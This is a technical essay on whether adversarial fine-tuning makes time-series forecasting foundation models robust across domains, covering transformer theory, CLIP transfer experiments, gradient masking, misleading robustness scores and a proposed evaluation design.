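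A rule that finds the largest feature in each example and predicts its sign is robust on every task, up to ε = 0.5. It identifies the reliable feature separately for each example, whereas the hardened linear classifier has learned to rely on a particular feature.

Hourly electricity load repeats every 24 steps, so adversarial fine-tuning may teach a forecasting model to rely on the reading 24 steps back. It may instead teach the model to find the cycle in the context and rely on readings one cycle back. Both rules make the same forecasts on hourly load, so the training loss is the same for both, even though only the second would also work on daily sales.

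### The theory of adversarially pretrained transformers

Kumano and colleagues show that a very simple transformer can learn to find the reliable features itself. It uses in-context learning, which means that it receives labelled examples (demonstrations) together with a new example to classify (the query), and its weights stay fixed. The transformer has a single attention layer without the usual softmax step. With a suitable choice of weights, such a layer computes

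$$\hat{y}=\sum_i m_i q_i,\qquad m_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}y_n x_{n,i},$$

where $q$ is the query and the $N$ demonstrations are inputs $x_n$ with labels $y_n$. Each feature of the query gets a weight equal to its average size in the demonstrations. New demonstrations change these weights without any further training.

Weighting by size makes the layer much harder to attack. Suppose each task has one large feature of size 20 and $k$ small ones of size 1, and the attacker can change each feature of the query by 2. With equal weights, the score is $20+k$ and the attack lowers it by $2(1+k)$, so the answer stays correct only if $k$ is below 18. With weights equal to the sizes, the score is $400+k$ and the attack lowers it by $2(20+k)$, so the answer stays correct if $k$ is below 360.

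The paper proves that adversarial pretraining across many tasks leads a single layer to focus on the large features of each task, including unseen ones. Those tasks may have several reliable features and some irrelevant ones. The result assumes that useful features mostly don't vary in opposite directions, and it fails if small features vastly outnumber large ones. It also applies to the weights that minimize the training loss, which a real training run may not find. Even in this simple setting, the robust model is less accurate on clean data than an ordinary one.

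Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, extends the theory to several layers. Here every task has the same underlying mean and covariance, but rotates the data in its own random direction. The best possible classifier for a task has some error under attack, and the transformer's excess over that error shrinks at least as fast as

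$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}+\frac{1}{N},$$

where $T$ is the number of pretraining tasks and $N$ is the number of clean demonstrations for each. Halving the first term takes four times as many tasks, and more demonstrations don't reduce it. Ordinary pretraining leaves a fixed gap even with unlimited tasks and demonstrations, except when the data have a very simple structure.

Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with softmax attention to separate pairs of image classes, and tested them on classes absent from pretraining. Adversarial pretraining raised accuracy under attack from 27.6% to 52.8% on Tiny ImageNet and from 23.8% to 62.4% on Caltech-256. Clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0% on Tiny ImageNet and from 78.0% to 74.6% on Caltech-256. The new classes came from the same image collection, so this test is closer to applying a model trained on electricity data to a new meter than to applying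 it to sales. Kumano wrote the proofs in the October 2026 preprint with help from generative AI tools, and reports checking them independently.

### How far the theory is from a forecaster

| | Single-layer theory | Multilayer theory | Adversarially fine-tuned forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | one linear attention layer | several linear attention layers | many nonlinear layers |
| Output | one of two labels | one of two labels | a path of numbers |
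| What the attacker changes | the query | the query | the context |
| Adversarial training | from the start, on many tasks | from the start, on many tasks | a short run after ordinary pretraining |
| What new tasks share with old ones | large and small features | mean and covariance | possibly very little |

The most serious difference is that the model in the theory learns which features to trust from clean demonstrations, while a forecaster has to learn this from past readings, which the attacker falsifies. In the formula above, a single false demonstration can move the output by any amount if the attacker can make its values large enough.

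Anwar and colleagues study attacks on in-context demonstrations in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024). Adversarial training made their eight-layer transformers more robust to these attacks. Longer contexts helped when the attacker could change a fixed number of demonstrations, but not when the attacker could change a fixed share of them. This supports the earlier suspicion that longer contexts look so harmful in forecasting tests partly because they let the attacker change more readings.

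A forecaster may still have some clean evidence. If the attacker changes only the last quarter of a 128-step context, the model could use the first 96 readings to estimate how reliable the last 32 are. The theory doesn't cover this case, but it doesn't rule it out.

The theory also assumes a different kind of training from fine-tuning on one dataset. A dataset of 300 household meters might count as 300 tasks, but they are all similar. The multilayer proof covers only new tasks that share the mean and covariance of the training tasks. The single-layer proof allows new tasks that differ more, but it assumes that each training task has a different reliable feature, which is not true of 300 meters with the same daily cycle. The closest practical equivalent to the training in the theory would be adversarial pretraining on many domains. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020)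 reports large robustness gains from adversarial pretraining on text. For a forecaster, by the earlier estimate, such pretraining would take about three thousand times as much computation as a short fine-tuning run.

### Evidence from image-text models

The third claim, that lower sensitivity persists on unfamiliar inputs, is the hardest to establish by argument. The training objective limits errors only near the fine-tuning data, and the earlier rule that switches between persistence and extrapolation shows how a model can appear robust near that data but fail elsewhere. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models behave this way, and researchers have run most of these on CLIP.

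CLIP is a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs to match images with text. To classify an image, it compares the image's embedding with the embeddings of captions such as "This is a photo of a dog" and picks the closest caption. It can therefore work on a new dataset without further training, much as a pretrained forecaster can.

In 2022, Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA, which adversarially fine-tunes CLIP on one dataset by pulling the embedding of each perturbed image towards the caption of its true class. This robustness carries over to other datasets without further training, as *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) notes. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), Schlarmann and colleagues introduced FARE, which ignores the labels and keeps the embedding of each perturbed image close to the original model's embedding of the clean one. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, TeCoA did best on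 ImageNet itself, but it lost much of its clean accuracy on 13 other datasets, where FARE kept far more.

*TIMA* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, AAAI 2026) allows a direct comparison of in-domain and transferred robustness. They fine-tuned CLIP with four methods on Tiny ImageNet, allowing each colour value to change by 1/255 of its range, then attacked the models with PGD at that limit and at eight times that limit. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The published averages include Tiny ImageNet, which *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) rightly describes as "not a strict zero-shot test", so the table averages the other 13 datasets separately.

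| Model | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Others, clean | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Others, 1/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 8/255 | Others, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 60.7 | 66.8 | 2.7 | 8.8 | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| TeCoA | 76.0 | 52.1 | 56.6 | 25.8 | 15.3 | 7.8 |
| PMG | 71.0 | 55.1 | 52.5 | 28.2 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| LAAT | 75.8 | 45.6 | 56.7 | 23.7 | 14.7 | 11.5 |
| TIMA | 77.8 | 57.9 | 56.8 | 30.8 | 41.3 | 20.1 |

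At the smaller budget, TeCoA gained 54 percentage points on Tiny ImageNet and 17 on the other datasets. Some of the others are harder even without an attack, so the share of clean accuracy kept under attack is a fairer measure. TeCoA kept about 75% on Tiny ImageNet and 50% elsewhere. A good part of the robustness transferred, though clean accuracy on the other datasets fell by almost 15 points. This comparison doesn't give the share $T$ defined earlier, because that would require fine-tuning a separate model on each of the 13 datasets.

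TeCoA's robustness varied widely between datasets. Under the weak attack, it kept 82% of its clean accuracy on STL-10, which has ten broad classes such as cats and trucks, but only 13% on car models and none on aircraft types. It kept just 30% on ImageNet, although it was fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of the same dataset. The number of classes and the similarity between them seem to matter more here than how closely the images resemble the fine-tuning data.

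Against the larger attack budget, TeCoA's advantage over undefended CLIP in new domains shrank to less than one percentage point, and PMG did worse than undefended CLIP. If a developer underestimates the attacker, the model may therefore stay robust in the fine-tuning domain but lose its robustness in other domains.

TIMA did much better, with 20.1% on the other datasets. Its main change is to require the correct caption to outscore captions it could be confused with by an extra margin during training. Ma, Cheng and colleagues observed that a strong attack reduces this margin more than a weak one does, and that the difference is fairly stable, so widening the margin under weak attacks also helps against strong ones. On CIFAR-10, adding the margin alone raised TeCoA's accuracy under the strong attack from 7.1% to 31.6%, close to the full method's 32.5%. Point forecasts have no such margin,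 so this improvement has no obvious counterpart in forecasting.

The scores under the strong attack are probably too high. Undefended CLIP classified more pet and food images correctly at 8/255 than at 1/255 (4.9% against 2.7% for pets, 10.1% against 4.0% for food). An attacker with the larger budget can use every perturbation the smaller budget allows, so PGD must have missed some of the most damaging ones at 8/255. Comparisons with other papers also need care, because *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) distinguishes a light training setting, with two attack steps at 1/255, from a stronger one, with ten steps at 2/255.

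These experiments are the largest body of evidence that adversarial fine-tuning on one dataset can protect a pretrained model on others, but the protection probably transfers less well in forecasting models. The image datasets all use the same range of colour values and contain edges, textures and shapes, and captions give them a common set of reference points. Electricity readings and sales figures may have little in common beyond being ordered sequences of numbers.

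### Uneven transfer between time-series domains

Cross-domain pretraining can do harm even between related domains. In their workshop paper, Zhang et al. attribute this harm to differences in sampling frequency and in how series evolve. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, also finds that a pretrained model's zero-shot accuracy depends strongly on the domains in its pretraining data.

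Neither paper tested attacks, and how well accuracy transfers doesn't show how well robustness does. Fine-tuning on electricity data could make a model's sales forecasts less accurate but also less sensitive to small changes in the input. A model whose accuracy transfers well may still be easy to attack, because it may rely on a real pattern in sales data that an attacker can easily fake.

The findings do matter for the error under attack, which is the clean error plus the damage from the attack. Suppose fine-tuning on electricity data reduces the damage on sales data by 0.20 but raises the clean error there by 0.25. The reduction in sensitivity has transferred, but the error under attack has risen by 0.05.

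The uneven image results, with poor transfer to ImageNet and good transfer to STL-10, suggest that developers shouldn't choose fine-tuning data by its domain label. Traffic data might protect electricity forecasts better than solar data do, even though solar output and electricity both count as energy. Developers can only find out by leaving each domain out of fine-tuning in turn and attacking the model on that domain.

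### From hourly load to daily sales

Suppose a developer hardens a model on smooth hourly electricity load, and a shop then uses it to forecast daily sales of a spare part. The part sold on only 8 of the last 128 days, all Saturdays, with four units sold each time. Sales data may be inherently harder to defend than electricity data. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, undefended models had a higher RED on shop sales than on electricity in nine of ten combinations of model and attack.

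If fine-tuning taught the model to rely on readings 24 steps apart, it will wrongly forecast zero sales next Saturday for a part that sells only on Saturdays. It will base that forecast on sales 24, 48, 72, 96 and 120 days earlier, and none of those days was a Saturday.

If the model learned to find the cycle first, it will use earlier Saturdays, but its protection still depends on how many. Suppose it averages the last five cycles and the attacker can change each of the last 32 readings by up to ε. On hourly load, only one of the five readings falls within the last 32, so the forecast moves by at most 0.2ε. On daily sales, four of the five do, so it moves by up to 0.8ε. A model that averages all 18 Saturdays in the context would move by at most 0.22ε and keep nearly all its protection. The hourly context contains only five full days, so averaging the last five cycles is the same as averaging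 all of them, and fine-tuning on hourly load alone can't favor either method. Adding daily and weekly series would let training distinguish between them.

Fine-tuning on smooth data may also leave a model unprepared for sudden jumps. In a smooth daily wave, consecutive hourly readings differ by at most about 0.37 standard deviations, and an attacker with ε = 0.5 can increase this to 1.37. Any difference between those two values during fine-tuning is therefore a sign of tampering, and the model may learn to discount it. In the sales data, a rise from zero to four units is a jump of 4.1 standard deviations, far larger than any the model saw in fine-tuning, with or without attacks. The model may treat real sales as tampering, or it may respond to them as strongly as it did before fine-tuning.

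The attack would also look different, because a real attacker would invent a few whole orders instead of changing many readings by fractions of a unit. One unit is slightly more than one standard deviation of this series, so if the budget is in standard deviations, even ε = 1 doesn't allow a single false sale. One invented order of four units on a recent Saturday without sales would move the average of the last five Saturdays by 0.8 units, and the average of all 18 by 0.22.

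Testing could easily miss a failure on this series. The part sells on fewer than half of Saturdays, so a forecast of zero every day has the lowest expected absolute error. That forecast has a normalised error of 1 with or without an attack, which gives a perfect RED of 0. A hardened model that had stopped responding to sales and always forecast zero would therefore look both accurate and robust. Checking its 0.9 quantile would reveal the failure, since that quantile should be four units on a Saturday.

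## How a measured gain can mislead

Adversarial fine-tuning can lower the measured error under attack without making a model more robust. The test attack may fail to find harmful perturbations that still exist, or the score may have improved because forecasts on unaltered data got worse. Transfer results can also mislead, because a domain left out of fine-tuning may have been in the pretraining data.

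### Gradients that lead the search astray

Gradient masking is apparent robustness that holds only against attackers who follow the model's gradients. Some defences produce it by design, for example by rounding their inputs, but adversarial training can also produce it by accident. The training loss falls whenever the search for perturbations returns weaker ones. This happens if the model becomes less sensitive to its input, but also if its gradients become less useful for finding strong perturbations.

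PGD uses only the sign of each gradient, so small gradients don't stop it as long as they point the right way. Fine ripples in the model's response can. Suppose that changing the latest reading by $t$ shifts the forecast by

$$t-0.1\sin(20t),$$

and the attacker may change the reading by up to 0.5. Going straight to the limit shifts the forecast by 0.55. PGD with a step size of 0.05, starting at $t=0.02$, moves to 0.07, where the slope sends it back to 0.02. It alternates between these two points for as long as it runs, and neither shifts the forecast by more than 0.03. Extra steps are useless here, but a new start close to the limit finds the worst case at once.

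In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences for image classifiers from a single conference. Seven relied on a form of gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partly. The other two defences both used adversarial training, which speaks for the method but doesn't vouch for every use of it. The same work lists signs of the problem:

- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box attack, although a white-box attacker could have run the black-box one too.
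- A one-step attack does more damage than an iterated one.
- Random sampling finds harmful perturbations where the gradient search finds none.
- A larger budget does no more damage, although it permits every perturbation that the smaller one does.
- An attack with no limit at all still fails on some inputs.

In the first version of the study by Zhang and colleagues, the black-box attack SimBA did more damage to TimeMoE than the gradient-based attack PGD on all eight datasets, a clear sign that PGD understated the model's vulnerability. TimeMoE's RED, which rises with damage, was 0.39 under SimBA and 0.25 under PGD on Seattle traffic, and 0.41 and 0.04 on Jena weather. Under PGD alone, TimeMoE was the most robust of the four models that PGD could attack, with a mean RED of 0.3 against 0.5 for UniTS. When the more damaging attack is used instead, TimeMoE's mean rises to 0.8 and UniTS is more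 robust.

The starting point could explain part of this, because an untargeted search begins near the clean forecast, where the gradient of the squared error is close to zero. Targeted attacks don't have that problem, since the target is some distance from the clean forecast. Yet SimBA also did better on all five targets that cover the whole horizon. The table shows what share of the distance to the target each attack removed for TimeMoE.

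| Target | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast upside down | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Forecast at half its size | −0.13 | 0.60 |
| Forecast at twice its size | −0.02 | 0.38 |
| Slower drift | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Faster drift | 0.12 | 0.46 |

PGD moved the forecast away from two of the targets. An appendix to the study nevertheless describes PGD as consistently the strongest attack at one fixed budget, which is hard to reconcile with these scores.

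If a developer fine-tuned TimeMoE against PGD attacks, its RED under PGD might fall from 0.3 to almost zero while the model remained about as vulnerable to SimBA as before.

### Perturbations borrowed from another model

In one study, TabPFN, the model for data tables, was robust when attacked directly but lost that robustness when the perturbations came from another source. In a bachelor's thesis at Leiden, *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks*, Scholten (2026) attacked TabPFN V2.0 on a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements per tumour. The attacker could change every measurement of a test case by up to $\epsilon$ standard deviations.

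PGD with 20 steps and 10 restarts rarely succeeded against TabPFN. Scholten then ran the same attack on two simple linear classifiers, logistic regression and a support vector machine (SVM), and tested TabPFN on the successful perturbations. The table shows how many of the 142 test cases TabPFN got wrong. The last two columns are calculated from the published transfer rates and may include up to three cases that TabPFN gets wrong without any attack.

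| $\epsilon$ | Direct PGD | Borrowed from logistic regression | Borrowed from SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12 | 37 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 91 | 96 |
| 0.75 | 42 | 117 | 120 |
| 1 | 56 | 129 | 129 |

At $\epsilon=0.5$, an attack that did not use TabPFN's gradients fooled it almost four times as often as one that followed them. Linear models have the same gradient everywhere, so following it cannot mislead the search. Scholten also found that doubling the restarts helped direct PGD more consistently than doubling the steps, as one would expect if the response has ripples like those in the example above.

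At the largest budget, a perturbation may make a malignant tumour's data look like those of a typical benign one, in which case a wrong answer is weak evidence of a flaw in the model. That explanation is less plausible at $\epsilon=0.25$, where borrowed perturbations already worked at least three times as often.

The pattern recurred on a dataset of spam emails, but on a radar dataset at $\epsilon=0.25$, borrowed perturbations did about as well as direct ones. Two other datasets had too few successful attacks to support a conclusion. Scholten used only the one-step attack on these four datasets to save computation, so a weak direct result there is less informative.

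None of these tests covers TabPFN-TS, where an attacker changes the labelled examples instead of the row to classify. But a similar test is easy to run on any hardened forecaster. A tester can fit a linear model to the series, shift each reading by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, and feed the result to the hardened model, then repeat this with every shift reversed. The test takes two forecasts per context.

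An evaluator can also compute perturbations on the original model, before hardening, and test them on the hardened copy. The two models have similar weights, and hardening can't have made the original's gradients less useful for finding perturbations. The transferred perturbations may fail for reasons unrelated to robustness, as they mostly did between the different forecasting models that Zhang and colleagues tested. A successful transfer is more informative because it proves that perturbations that harm the hardened model exist.

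### Checks for a hardened forecaster

The tester should recompute every attack on the hardened weights and keep adding steps until the error stops rising. The tester should also use enough random restarts. If one random start in ten leads to the worst perturbation, ten starts have a 65% chance of finding it, and fifty have a 99.5% chance.

Black-box attacks need far more queries than the 500 that Zhang and colleagues allowed for zeroth-order optimisation.

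Averaging errors separately for each attack can understate the damage. Suppose PGD produces errors of 1.0 and 0.2 on two contexts, and SimBA produces 0.3 and 0.9. Each attack averages 0.6, but averaging the larger error for each context gives 0.95, which is closer to the true worst case.

The tester designs an adaptive attack with the defence in mind. Against adversarial fine-tuning, this means varying whatever the training attack kept fixed. If training always altered the last quarter of the context, the test should also alter older readings. Against a detector, the attack should search for perturbations that the detector accepts. Against a pool of varied copies, it should average the gradients over many random draws. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner handled rounding by keeping it when computing the output and replacing it with a smooth function when computing the gradient. A similar substitution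 might allow a gradient attack on the original Chronos.

The test should include attack budgets well beyond the training budget, up to the point where the forecasts fail. With no limit, an attacker can replace the whole context with readings from another series and get the forecast for that series instead. If the error barely rises even at very large budgets, either the search for an attack is failing or the model doesn't use its context. Running the model on a few very different series can distinguish the two, because a model that doesn't use its context will give the same forecast for all of them.

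The test should include targeted attacks because a model can resist large errors and still follow a slow drift. A drift resembles the real changes a forecaster has to track, so training is less likely to have removed the model's response to it. The tester should report the absolute distance between the attacked forecast and the target, along with the same distance without an attack.

### A better score from worse forecasts

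Even when the attack is thorough, the choice of score can make a defence look better than it is. Suppose fine-tuning raises the clean error from 0.10 to 0.15 and lowers the attacked error from 0.60 to 0.45. RED, the rise in error under attack divided by the clean error, then falls by 60%, from 5 to 2, although the attacked error falls by only 25% and the clean error rises by 50%.

RED equals the attacked error divided by the clean error, minus 1, so a defence can lower RED by raising the clean error instead of lowering the attacked error. The table compares three hypothetical defences.

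| Model | Clean error | Attacked error | RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.60 | 5 |
| Defence described above | 0.15 | 0.45 | 2 |
| Defence that only harms accuracy | 0.20 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Defence that halves both errors | 0.05 | 0.30 | 5 |

A defence that gives no protection and doubles the clean error ties for the best RED score, while the defence every operator would choose scores no better than having none.

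Averaging ratios over many series adds another distortion. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, compared thirteen forecasting methods using errors divided by those of a naive forecast. One series recorded hydropower in a Danish region that has practically none, so the naive forecast was almost perfect. Two neural networks predicted slightly more than zero and scored about 400 million and 60 million on it. That series, one of 47, raised their average for the whole group to around a million, while the ranking of the methods stayed the same. RED has the same weakness, since a context whose error rises from 0.001 to 0.101 has a RED of 100 and counts as much in the average as a hundred contexts whose errors doubled.

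Scores for forecast intervals can mislead too. In the same comparison, the 80% intervals of the six pretrained models contained only 62 to 69% of outcomes on Danish electricity data. Adversarial fine-tuning tends to widen intervals, so it could bring coverage closer to 80% and improve the quantile score without making the model harder to attack. Adler and colleagues found pretrained models better calibrated on other data, so a tester needs to measure coverage both before and after fine-tuning.

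### Out-of-domain data that the model already knows

Zhang and colleagues report robustness gains with out-of-domain data, but pretraining may already have covered the test domains, so the gains don't show that those domains were new to the models.

To test pretrained models on data they could not have been trained on, Moghadasi and Ghaderi started every forecast on 1 January 2026 and drew on five domains whose publishers release new data continuously. They compared six pretrained models with four classical methods and three models trained on each dataset. The table shows some of the errors, divided by those of a naive forecast on past data. Lower values are better.

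| Data | Series | Best classical method | Chronos-2 | TimesFM 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 500 | 0.928 | 0.734 | 0.695 |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 500 | 1.499 | 1.106 | 1.089 |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 500 | 0.746 | 0.620 | 0.621 |
| Weather, hourly | 300 | 1.191 | 1.043 | 1.073 |
| Air quality, hourly | 379 | 1.024 | 0.895 | 0.903 |
| Electricity, hourly | 46 | 1.045 | 1.155 | 1.201 |
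| Exchange rates, daily | 29 | 2.405 | 2.390 | 2.400 |

The pretrained models did best on the Wikipedia, weather and air quality data. A classical method ranked first on electricity, but it was not clearly ahead of the leading pretrained models. No method stood out on exchange rates. Neither the strength of seasonality nor the amount of noise in the series explained where pretraining helped.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest instead that the gains came from familiarity with the data. Wikipedia page views make up most of TimesFM's pretraining data, and the gains were largest there. To check whether Wikipedia was easy for every pretrained model, they ranked the six models against each other on each series. TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places better than Chronos models on Wikipedia, but only 0.09 places better elsewhere. The models could not have memorised the answers, because the test window came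 after their pretraining data, but they had still learned how page views tend to behave.

The effect is modest, and most of it comes from daily data. TimesFM 2.5 had about 5% less error than Chronos-2 on daily page views, but no advantage on monthly ones. The argument also depends on the Chronos models having been trained on much less Wikipedia data than TimesFM 2.5, and developers rarely disclose enough about their training data to check this.

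Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrongly state that all six models predate 2026. Jain and Sen announced one of them, TimesFM-3, on 31 August 2026. Its model card, Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, gives November 2023 as the cutoff for Wikipedia data, so that part of the pretraining data can't contain the test window. TimesFM 2.5 shows nearly the same advantage on daily page views, so the finding doesn't depend on the newer model.

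Prior exposure to the test data matters for adversarial fine-tuning because the datasets in the attack study are old and public. Moghadasi and Ghaderi say that ETT, the source of the electricity transformer measurements, is in every pretraining corpus, though their own remarks about disclosure make "every" hard to verify. If a model has memorised parts of a series, it may reproduce the values that came next even when an attacker has altered the context, and so look robust. Even without memorisation, fine-tuning on traffic may protect electricity forecasts only because the model had already learned the patterns of electricity data in pretraining. A firm whose series resemble nothing in the pretraining data couldn't count on the same protection.

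### A test that would settle transfer

A convincing test would use at least two current models with usable gradients, such as TimesFM 2.5 and Chronos-2, and eight domains that differ in their patterns and sampling rates. Its test windows would postdate the models, and two of the domains would not appear in the developers' lists of pretraining data.

For each domain, the tester fine-tunes one copy of the model with attacks and a control copy without them, for the same number of steps. Because chance can produce small gains, the tester repeats this with three random seeds, which gives 48 fine-tuned copies of each model. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's comparison, the average error of the trained networks varied by up to 8% between seeds.

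The tester then attacks every copy on all eight domains, using the checks above, and publishes the absolute clean and attacked errors for each pair. The tester should also report results for a simple rule, such as repeating the last cycle, beside these errors. If the rule has a lower attacked error than the hardened model, an operator who fears attacks would do better to use the rule.

Let $A^{\text{ord}}_{ij}$ and $A^{\text{adv}}_{ij}$ be the attacked errors on domain $j$ after ordinary and adversarial fine-tuning on domain $i$. The protection that the attacks in training add is

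$$G_{ij}=A^{\text{ord}}_{ij}-A^{\text{adv}}_{ij}.$$

When $i=j$, $G_{ij}$ measures in-domain protection. Averaging $G_{ij}$ over the other seven fine-tuning domains measures the protection that transfers to domain $j$. The same subtraction using errors on clean inputs gives the loss in accuracy.

The number of test domains limits how firm the conclusion can be, however many contexts each contains. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) treats each test dataset as one observation and uses a sign-flip test. If fine-tuning had no effect, each dataset's result would be as likely to be positive as negative. Four datasets have 16 possible sign patterns, so even if all four results agree, the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. At least six domains are needed to reach the usual threshold of 0.05, and eight can reach 0.008.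 The test is only approximate here because the same fine-tuned copies contribute to several domains. A non-significant result wouldn't prove that nothing transfers, so the tester should decide beforehand what size of gain would be too small to matter.

Most of the computation goes into the attacks. The whole grid takes about 70% of the computation of one ordinary pass over TimesFM's pretraining data, assuming the training run from the earlier compute example, 200 test contexts per domain, three budgets, and five restarts of 100 steps. Using 1,000 contexts and the 4,800 attack steps per context from the first version of the attack study would take as much computation as nearly ten such passes.

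If the control copies resist attacks as well as the hardened ones do, the gain came from extra training. If in-domain protection is large but transferred protection is close to zero, a developer has to harden the model separately for each domain. Protection may also transfer to the six familiar domains but not to the two new ones. Two new domains are too few to establish that, since the smallest possible p-value with two domains is 0.5. A laboratory could test more new domains by pretraining a small model several times, withholding a different domain each time, then hardening each version on the remaining domains and attacking it on the withheld one.
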